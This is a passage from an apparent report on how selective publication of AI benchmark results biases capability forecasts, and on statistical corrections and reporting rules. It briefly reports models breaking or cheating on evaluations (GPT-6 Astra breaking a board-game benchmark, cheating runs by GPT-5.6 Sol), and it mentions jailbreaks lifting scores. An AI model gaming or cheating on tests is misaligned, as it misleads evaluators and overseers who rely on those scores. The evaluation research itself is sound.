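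Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, which violates an assumption behind the usual guarantees for such methods. When several sources gave a score for the same model and benchmark, they preferred the developer's release announcement to independent leaderboards. They wanted to help people decide which tests to run, and an error of a few points matters little for that. A forecaster who wants to remove developers' bias should prefer the independent leaderboards.

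Survey research shows that these methods are hard to judge when a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten ways of filling in missing survey answers. When answers were missing at random, ranking the methods by average error gave much the same order as ranking them by two other measures of quality, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.83. When missingness depended on the answers themselves, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.01, so a method that looks best on one measure may do poorly on another.

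Filling in missing results is easier to defend when they are missing for a technical reason. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) evaluated 18 models on more than 61,000 prompts but lacked 4.29% of the results, mainly because some model versions were no longer available. The study predicted the missing results from the available ones. Even if those predictions were off by 10 points on average, the overall mean would move by less than half a point.

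When so few results are missing, an analyst can also drop the incomplete tests. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing only 1.15% of its outputs, but the missing outputs were concentrated in three models. One of them had no outputs for six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios. Re-ranking the models on only the scenarios that all 18 had completed left the top and bottom unchanged and moved seven models in the middle. This wouldn't work for the ECI, because very few benchmarks have scores for every model.

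### Weighting by the chance of being tested

If an analyst knows how likely each model was to be tested, they can give more weight to the kinds of models that evaluators usually skip. A model with a probability p of being tested gets a weight of 1/p:

**corrected mean = sum of (score / p) / sum of (1 / p), over the tested models**

In the earlier example of ten systems, evaluators test each of the top five with probability 0.8 and each of the bottom five with probability 0.2. On average they test four strong systems, with a mean score of 80 and a weight of 1.25 each, and one weak system, with a score of 30 and a weight of 5. The corrected mean is (4 × 80 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / (4 × 1.25 + 5) = 55, which is the true mean.

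To weight the results, the analyst needs a list of all the models, including the untested ones, and has to know what determined which models were tested. Weighting can't correct for a developer that looks at a score and then decides whether to publish it, because the probability of publication depends on scores that the analyst can't see. Weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few results. In the example, the one weak system counts as much as the four strong ones together. If evaluators never test weak systems, no weight can make up for the missing results.

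*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with the assumption that a few factors explain most differences between models across task categories. The study tested the method on real comparisons between language models by computing estimates from 20% of the data and checking them against results from the full set. Forecasters can't make this check when developers withhold some of their results.

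### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman devised a correction for cases where selection does depend on the unseen result. In its simplest form, it says

**average visible score = true average + c × λ(p)**

Here p is the share of models tested, and c measures how strongly being tested is associated with a high score. The factor λ comes from the normal distribution and shrinks as evaluators test a larger share of models. It is 1.16 when they test 30%, 0.35 when they test 80%, and 0 when they test all of them.

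To estimate c, the analyst needs something that affects whether a model gets tested but not its score. Suppose an institute tests 80% of the models released in quiet months but only 30% in busy months, when it prioritizes models that look strong. The tested models average 53.5 in quiet months and 61.6 in busy ones. If the models released in busy months are no better than the others, the 8.1-point difference must come from selection. The two values of λ differ by 0.81, so c is 10, and the true average is 53.5 − 10 × 0.35 = 50.

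Few factors affect whether a model gets tested without also being related to its capability. An institute's workload affects which models it tests, but the institute may be busy because several leading developers have just released their best models, in which case the correction would remove a real difference. The price of running a model also affects whether it gets tested, but expensive models tend to be more capable. An institute could solve this problem by choosing at random which models to test when it can't test them all. Without a suitable factor, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution.

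### Estimating the chance of publication

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. For a given true effect, their model is

**density of x among published results = density of x among all results × p(x) / average of p**

where p(x) is the probability that a result of x gets published. If researchers repeat published studies in the same way and report every repeat, the pairs of results reveal the relative size of p(x) for different results.

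For AI, the pairs could be a developer's benchmark score and an independent re-run with the same settings. Suppose that in 30 pairs the developer's published score beats a rival's but the re-run doesn't, and in 10 pairs the reverse happens. Without selection, the two outcomes would be equally common, because both scores come from the same model and test. The 3 to 1 ratio therefore suggests that developers are three times as likely to publish a winning score as a losing one. The ratio doesn't show how many scores are missing, because developers could be publishing 90% of wins and 30% of losses, or 9% and 3%. Andrews and Kasy note that a count of unpublished studies, for example from a register, would add information.

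The method has found strong selection in other fields. In experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than others. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about 3 times more likely to be published than those that found no significant effect. In research on deworming, selection seemed to favour studies that found no significant effect on children's weight, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

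Epoch AI's re-runs of GPQA Diamond already supply some of the necessary pairs. Most of them match, but one exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to different test settings. The method would wrongly count them as selective publication, so the settings have to match. (A second version of the method compares studies with different standard errors instead of repeats, but benchmark scores vary too little in this respect.)

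Once the analyst has an estimate of p(x), they can correct each published result. In the earlier example, teams test a prompting method with a standard error of 2 points and publish only significant gains. The correction that makes the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low reduces a published gain of 4.6 points to about 1.0, one of 4.8 to 2.2, and one of 5.2 to 3.7. Because small differences between published results become large ones after correction, a single corrected result is of little use to a forecaster.

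### Results known only to exceed a limit

A censored result is easier to deal with, because the analyst knows which side of the limit it is on. For a result known only to be above L, the analyst uses the probability of exceeding L in place of the probability of a particular value:

**probability of a result above L = 1 − Φ((L − μ) / σ)**

Here μ is the value the trend predicts, σ is the typical scatter around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst then looks for the trend that makes all the results, exact and censored, most likely.

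Suppose four models are released at four-month intervals, with time horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, but the test can't measure beyond 16 hours. If a forecaster records the last one as exactly 16 hours, the best-fitting straight line on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. If they record it as "above 16", the line through the first three models still fits and gives the correct doubling time of 4 months.

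The censored result adds little information, though. The first three models largely determine the fitted line. It would be almost the same whether the fourth model's true horizon was 17 hours or 500, so the forecaster would miss a slowdown or an acceleration. The estimate also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the shape of the trend and the scatter beyond the limit.

The same method works for vague public statements. A forecaster could have entered the speedup in Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 as a value between 1 and 2. An analyst can also treat a run that stops at a token limit as needing more tokens than the limit, but some of those runs would have failed with any number of tokens.

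### Worst-case bounds

All these corrections rely on assumptions about the missing results. The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with no assumptions and calculating the range of possible answers. Suppose developers report scores for 70% of models, with a mean of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean for all models would be 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 if every missing score were 0, and 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72 if every missing score were 1. On this scale, the width of the range always equals the share of scores that are missing, however many models there are.

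The analyst can then add assumptions one at a time and see what each contributes.

| Assumption about the missing 30% | Range for the full mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| They average at least 0.25, the score from guessing on a four-option test | 0.495 to 0.72 |
| They also average no more than the reported models | 0.495 to 0.60 |

The second assumption is fairly safe for a multiple-choice test. The third is reasonable if developers mostly withhold weak results. For a test of dangerous skills, they may withhold strong results instead, and the range would then be 0.60 to 0.72.

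Worst-case bounds are almost useless for the ECI's data. With 81% of the scores missing, the range for the mean score would be 81 percentage points wide.

Bounds on a change are even wider than bounds on a level. If the reported mean rises from 0.60 to 0.70 the next year, with 30% of models still missing, the true change could be anything from −0.23 to +0.37. An assumption about the gap between the mean scores of reported and missing models narrows this range greatly. If the gap stays the same, the true change is exactly 0.10. If the gap could grow or shrink by up to 0.10, the true change is between 0.07 and 0.13.

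### How strong would suppression have to be?

Sensitivity analysis turns the question around and asks how much withholding it would take to overturn a conclusion. The bias in an average is

**bias = share withheld × gap between the published and the withheld results**

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. For selective reporting to explain the whole acceleration, the bias would have had to grow by 0.337 units a year, or about 0.51 units over the year and a half to October 2025. The table shows how much weaker the models would have to look on the withheld benchmarks by then, assuming there was no such bias before April 2024.

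| Share of results withheld | Required gap | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 units | GPT-3 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 units | GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.05 |
| 80% | 0.6 units | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.56 |

The calculation is only approximate because it treats all benchmarks as equally informative. Developers would have had to hide half of all results, and their models would have had to do about as badly as GPT-4 on the hidden benchmarks. This is very unlikely, especially since independent evaluators also supply many of the scores.

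Selective reporting could still explain part of the acceleration. If the whole 0.12-unit difference between reported and unreported benchmarks had arisen since April 2024, the acceleration would fall from 1.95 to about 1.7. With a difference of 0.3 units, which the test couldn't rule out, it would fall to about 1.4. The estimate is also uncertain because Ho and colleagues' detection method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

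The same calculation can test whether an acceleration is missing from the public trend because developers withheld results. Epoch AI's public trend rose by about 14 points a year up to September 2026. If the true rise in the last year was 21 points, the published scores would have to understate the best models by 7 points by the end of that year. If developers withheld half of the results, the withheld ones would have to imply a capability 14 points higher than the published ones, equal to a full year of progress. Developers have little reason to hide that many strong results for a model they are selling. But the calculation covers only released models. When a developer keeps a model entirely private, there are no published scores to start from, and the public record puts no upper limit on how capable that model is.

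## How well can anyone forecast from so few measurements?

Even if developers published every score, forecasters would have only a handful of new frontier models each year, and they would have to extend a line well past the last one. The error to expect from this has a standard formula. For a straight line fitted to n models,

**variance of the forecast error = s²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)**

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, x₀ is the date of the forecast, x̄ is the average release date of the models, and Sxx is the sum of the release dates' squared distances from x̄. The three terms in the brackets account for the scatter of the future model itself, uncertainty about the height of the line, and uncertainty about its slope. The slope term grows with the square of the distance between x₀ and x̄, so it dominates long forecasts.

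Suppose time horizons scatter around their trend by 0.5 doublings, so a typical model is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.4. Five models come out at equal intervals over one year, and a forecaster wants the horizon two years after the last of them. Then x₀ − x̄ is 2.5 years, Sxx is 0.625, and the terms in brackets add up to 1 + 0.2 + 10 = 11.2. The standard error is 0.5 × √11.2, or 1.7 doublings. Because the forecaster must also estimate the scatter, s, from only five points, a 95% range extends 3.18 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, or ±5.3 doublings. If the line predicts a horizon of 100 hours, the range runs from 2.5 hours to about 4,000.

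The table gives the 95% range in doublings for other cases.

| Models | Period they cover | One year past the data | Two years past the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | ±3.5 | ±5.3 |
| 13 | 1 year | ±1.9 | ±2.7 |
| 5 | 3 years | ±2.4 | ±2.9 |
| 13 | 3 years | ±1.4 | ±1.6 |

Five models spread over three years are almost as useful for a two-year forecast as 13 models from a single year. But the longer series helps only if the pace of progress stayed the same for all three years.

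These ranges assume that the trend is a straight line and that the models are an unselected sample. If evaluators saw only the models above the line, the scatter would look like 0.3 doublings instead of 0.5. The first range in the last column would then shrink from ±5.3 to about ±3.2, making the forecaster more confident without good reason.

A close fit to a straight line can't rule out a curve that is about to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that METR fits its trend as if the estimated horizons were exact, and takes the close fit (an R² of 0.98) as strong evidence of exponential growth. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months but will level off at five times their present level. Today they would be only 0.3 doublings below a pure exponential, less than the normal scatter. Two years later, the exponential forecast would be about four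 doublings too high.

### Which years to include

METR's published doubling time depends heavily on the year the data starts. The table shows the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and how long it would take, at each rate, to get from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to month-long tasks, new tasks |
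|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 32 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 14 months |

(The 2019 figure for the new tasks still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest them.)

Either period is defensible, because the long series has more models and the short one leaves out years when developers trained models differently. The choice moves the forecast by a year and a half, and an interval around a line fitted to one period doesn't include that uncertainty.

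Ho and colleagues' forecast has the same problem. They estimate a frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or 1.35 to 2.0 units over three years. Their own estimate of the pace since April 2024 gives 2.07 units over the same three years, and the pace before that date gives 1.06, both outside the interval.

Changing the tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the seven models with horizons from both sets of tasks. One doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval from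 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured on both sets.

### Where to put the break

A forecaster who believes progress has sped up also has to decide when the change began. In its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted one line to its models' scores before a chosen model and another to the scores from that model on. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth becomes 1.86 times as fast, rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raises the second slope to 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the slope before the break. After a year, forecasts from these two slopes differ by almost 39 points, about twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on the ECI.

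The larger figure depends on two models released two months apart. An error of 2 points in the difference between their scores changes the slope by 12 points a year. METR's autumn review of Anthropic, which included several newer models, produced an estimate of 1.9.

Before that review, Todd wrote that a single data point should have a minimal effect on the best guess of the trend. This is right for a long series but not for a short one. Suppose a new model is two doublings above a line that rises by three doublings a year. If the line is fitted to 13 models over three years, adding the new one shortens the doubling time from 4 months to 3.7. If it is fitted to five models over one year, the doubling time falls to 2.9 months.

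### How forecasting methods do on past data

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its predictions with later results. In an early example from 2024, David Owen used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks.

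Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the model's Chatbot Arena score or a single number summarising its results on several benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

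| Starting from | Direct | Through the Arena score | Through the benchmark summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 to 10 points is small enough to be useful, but some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence on how the methods perform over longer periods. Few models were at the frontier, so the differences between the methods could partly be luck. Choosing the best of the six methods also creates a winner's curse, since the chosen method will probably have a larger error on new models than it had in the test.

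The real forecasts used the second-best method, which relies on Arena scores, because almost every public frontier model has one. Any selection bias in those scores therefore carries over into the forecasts.

The same team left out training compute because developers no longer publish it for most frontier models. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, only seven have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon but only eight have a compute estimate. Costa chose the sample by hand, so the exact shares wouldn't apply to all models.

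Newer back-tests show how quickly methods fail outside the range of their data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a new model's ability by having AI judges compare it pairwise with older reference models. On science tasks, its prediction error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. The method also got worse when predicting older models from newer ones, so the problem was the distance between the models, not the direction of progress.

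Many of the methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a few questions also do poorly when they are fitted to weaker models and used to predict stronger ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted such methods to models from the weaker part of each dataset and tested them on the top 30%. Of the methods that rely on patterns among the models they were fitted to, all but AIPW did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. AIPW had been among the less accurate methods when the old and new models were similar, so a forecaster who picked a method by its accuracy on similar models would have picked the wrong one for the strongest models.

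A back-test can also skip the hardest part of forecasting, which is extrapolating to models trained with more compute than any before. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits its curves to models from one period and tests them on models from the next, with the last three periods each lasting three months. It tests only models whose training compute falls within the range of the earlier data. This is a fair check on whether the relationship between compute and scores changes over time, but it doesn't test the extrapolation that forecasters usually need.

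### How forecasters have done

Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 can now be compared with results. One comes from Pimpale and colleagues' trend lines, and the other from an AI Digest survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score by the end of 2025 |
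|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median was off by about 10 points on average across the four benchmarks scored in percent. It was too high once, too low twice and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. The trend lines had similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The trend-line forecast for RE-Bench was much too low, partly because it used scores that METR had obtained without trying hard to get the models' best performance. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to match the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models matched it about a year early. That was well within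 the range, but the range was so wide that few outcomes could have contradicted the forecast.

According to Epoch AI, many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because such scores would attract scrutiny. They were therefore predicting what developers would disclose as well as what models could do, and they erred by expecting too much secrecy.

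Forecasts of wider effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares subject experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading,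 according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The same post reports wide disagreement in the institute's newer panel. The panel's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, are low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expect models to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030.

Forecasters sometimes expect too much. For example, they greatly overestimated novices' success in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. But respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. These results are compatible because a company can raise its rating without a laboratory trial showing that novices succeed.

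*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, erred mostly in the other direction. In a self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

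The 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The grade for time horizons varies even more, depending on which path progress is compared with. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published path, which contained an error.

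The scenario's team did better as individual forecasters. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. They did well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low, and were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. On a path as fast as *AI 2027*, models would have an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. METR's November update puts the best models at about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as on METR's main chart, the 80% horizon is even shorter and models are well behind that path. But *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early in the year, predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and the November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown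 so far. The AI Futures Project's timelines grew longer during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they had become slightly shorter by August 2026.

### Questions that never resolve

Selective measurement also makes it harder to tell which forecasters to trust. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four areas. OpenAI removed one area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts for it.

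The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The survey's median forecasts for the other three areas were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings, so their score was 0.26. The median forecast for persuasion was 40%. If OpenAI had kept that category and left its rating unchanged, the overall score would have been 0.23. If it had raised the rating, the score would have been 0.28. With so few questions, the one missing outcome determines whether the group scores better or worse than answering 50% every time.

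The damage is worse when a question's outcome affects whether it resolves. Many forecasts are conditional, such as "if an evaluator tests this model, will its horizon exceed 16 hours?", and the organisers drop the question if no usable result appears. Suppose three forecasters answer 20 such questions, each choosing one probability and giving it for all 20, and the true answer is yes for 14 of them. The table shows their Brier scores.

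| Forecaster's answer | All 20 questions | Half of the yes cases dropped | Half of the no cases dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 85% | 0.23 | 0.35 | **0.15** |

The forecaster who said 70% was exactly right about the frequency and scores best if every question resolves. But the most cautious forecaster scores best if evaluators can't test half of the strongest models, and the most confident scores best if developers withhold half of the weak results. In either of these cases, someone who picks forecasters by their record will pick people whose errors match the bias in the evidence.

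Questions about whether a model will reach a given time horizon tend to go unresolved when the answer is yes. Todd used Anthropic's benchmark scores to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. METR had too few long tasks to report more than a lower bound of 16 hours, so Todd's estimate could have been right or far too high. A forecast of 17 hours would have fitted the result equally well.

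Evaluators may also stop running SWE-bench Verified before questions about it resolve. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so 90% is close to the highest score possible without cheating. Evaluators have the least reason to keep running a benchmark when scores are near that limit, which is also when a question about reaching 90% is close to resolving. If they stop early, organisers can drop the question, which removes a likely yes, or count it as a no, which penalises forecasters who expected fast progress.

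Replacing a retired benchmark with its successor requires converting scores between the two. Costa tried this with six models scored on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line linking the two sets of scores was 0.98 on one common statistical scale, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. The answer to a forecasting question could therefore depend on which scale the organisers chose.

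Even a resolved question may rest on partial results. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The tasks have different maximum scores, so the highest possible average is 1.82 across all seven but between 1.54 and 2.03 across five, depending on which two are missing. On OSWorld, Epoch AI updated the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, which raised the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

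### What more data would fix

More measurements reduce variance, the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance, but they leave bias unchanged if they come from the same selective process. Suppose selective reporting makes the trend line too steep by one doubling a year, but the line is correct at the midpoint of the data. If the data cover one year, a forecast for two years after they end is 2.5 years from the midpoint, so it will be 2.5 doublings too high on average. The table uses the same scatter of 0.5 doublings as before.

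| Models in the year | Typical error without bias | Typical error with bias | Chance that the 95% range contains the outcome, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 doublings | 3.0 doublings | 81% |
| 13 | 1.2 doublings | 2.8 doublings | 54% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 doublings | 2.5 doublings | 0.1% |

Extra models cut the typical error by more than two thirds when there is no bias, but barely reduce it when there is. In the biased case, they also narrow the forecast range so much that it almost always misses the outcome, whereas the range from five models is wide enough to show that the forecast is uncertain.

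A shortage of models probably no longer affects METR's long-run trend much. A chart on Dror Poleg's site, based on METR's results for models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures of 196 and 131. Changing the tasks had moved the since-2023 figure by 34 days, far more than the newer models did. The trend since 2024 is based on fewer models, so new ones would improve that estimate more.

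More results from the same evaluator may also add less information than they seem to. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 come from METR's time-horizon work. If METR's tasks overstate long horizons more than short ones, each new METR result will contain that error, and the points could lie very close to a line with the wrong slope.

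## Which testing and reporting rules would reduce the bias?

A rule can reduce selection bias by fixing a choice before anyone knows the result, or by giving the choice to someone with no stake in the result. The table lists the main proposals and the choices each one constrains.

| Rule | Choice it constrains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register tests in advance | Which results to publish, and which score counts | Tests often have to change during the work |
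| Report tests in a standard format | Which details of a published test to leave out | Some details are hazardous |
| Run the same tests on every model | Which models and benchmarks to compare | Developers can train for a fixed test |
| Draw real tasks at random | Which tasks to test | People have to mark the results |
| Give outside evaluators access and the right to publish | Which internal evidence the public sees | Trade secrets and expense |

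### Registering tests in advance

The best-known evidence for registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after registration became compulsory, 2 (8%) did.

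Such a large drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen a favourable outcome after seeing their data. But the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around the same time. Patients in the later trials may already have been taking effective drugs, leaving less for a new treatment to add, or researchers may have found the most effective treatments first. The evidence about registration's effect would be better if different fields had introduced it in different years.

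In AI, forecasters could at least use a register to count the missing results. Suppose a developer publishes seven benchmark scores that average 70%, and the register shows that it ran 12 benchmarks. The average over all 12 must lie between 41% and 82.5%. That range is wide, but without the register a forecaster wouldn't know that five scores were missing.

AI tests are hard to specify in advance because models do things that nobody planned for. For example, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. An evaluator may then have to change the test. A register can allow this if the original entry stays visible and the evaluator records the date of each change, the reason, and whether they had already seen the score. If METR had registered its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, its standard estimate, which counts cheating runs as failures,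 would have been the main result, and the two much higher estimates would have been additional analyses.

Developers may also object that a public entry would reveal an unreleased model. They could file the entry with an outside institute, which would publish only the number of entries until the model was released.

### Standard reports

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, applies to benchmark results in developers' reports. Among other things, a developer would state:

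- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on during the test
- the number of questions and runs, and the uncertainty in the score
- how well people do on the test, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense
- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability
- what would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance
- how it expects models to perform in the near future

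The item on safeguards matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions will look less capable than it would after a jailbreak. Details of the questions matter too. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it tested o3. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a forecaster who compared the score with older ones without knowing about the change would underestimate progress.

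STREAM sets criteria for how well a developer describes a test, not for how good the test is. It also doesn't require the developer to list every test it ran. A developer could run four biology benchmarks, describe only the most reassuring one in full, and still meet most of the criteria.

If details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same body could also confirm that the report covers every relevant test. The STREAM checklist has no item for this confirmation, but adding one would fill its largest gap without revealing anything hazardous.

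*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter form for general-purpose models. The developer would list the languages and input types it tested and report each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. Other fields would cover safety tests and outside risk assessments. The developer would also have to provide a way to challenge its claims.

The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists scores for 11 capability benchmarks but gives no metric for six of them. Its fields for safety tests and outside assessments contain only "N.A." The form makes these gaps visible, whereas readers of an ordinary launch announcement could easily overlook them.

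However, readers can't tell from "N.A." whether the developer skipped a test or ran it and withheld the score. Dhar and colleagues also don't make any evaluation compulsory, because they want to spare developers the computing cost, so a developer can hide a poor capability score by leaving out the whole row. Cards could replace "N.A." with "not run", "run but not published" and "not applicable", and all list a common set of benchmarks, with almost no extra work. A developer would then have to lie to hide a score on any of those benchmarks. But neither standard can make anyone run a missing test, and nor can the VERSIO-AI checklist for academic papers.

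### Common tests and random samples

Running the same tests on every model would stop evaluators from choosing different benchmarks for different models, and it might not require more testing than they already do. Running five benchmarks on each of the 179 models in Ho and colleagues' data would produce 895 scores, about a third fewer than the data contains. Testing could still cost more if the five included long agentic tasks.

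A fixed test becomes less informative once developers know the questions, so an evaluator can instead draw new questions at random from a private pool for each test. Suppose the pool has 2,000 questions, the first 200 used leak, and a developer trains its next model to answer all 200. If the model can solve half of the other questions, it would score 100% on the old test but about 55% on a new random draw of 200. This protection weakens as more draws leak. After ten, the developer would know about 65% of the pool, so the evaluator has to keep adding questions of similar difficulty. Random draws also make comparisons noisier, since two equally good models will often differ by a few points just because they got different questions.

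Evaluators could put their results in a shared repository with a common format. This would make results easier to find, but it would reduce selection bias only if developers couldn't choose which results to submit. Otherwise the repository would have the same gaps as their launch tables. A register would need automatic logging, and the same logs could fill the repository so that evaluators wouldn't have to enter the same details on several forms.

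Epoch AI has started auditing benchmarks in its Benchmark Reviews, which mark each one as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. The reviews help forecasters judge why a score is missing, though they don't recover the score. A developer that drops a verified benchmark can't easily blame faulty questions.

Random sampling could also correct the bias in records of real use. A company would log its tasks before staff decided which to give to an AI, and an evaluator would draw 100 at random for the AI to attempt. If the AI succeeded at 40, the 95% interval for its success rate on all the company's tasks would be about 30% to 50%, regardless of which tasks staff usually delegate. The log should come from the company's ordinary task tracker, because developers in METR's uplift trials held back tasks when they could choose which to submit.

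Marking the results takes the most work. If an expert needs two hours to judge each task, testing one model on 100 tasks takes 200 hours. Many real tasks also involve confidential information, so the evaluator may have to exclude some of them, which brings back part of the bias.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

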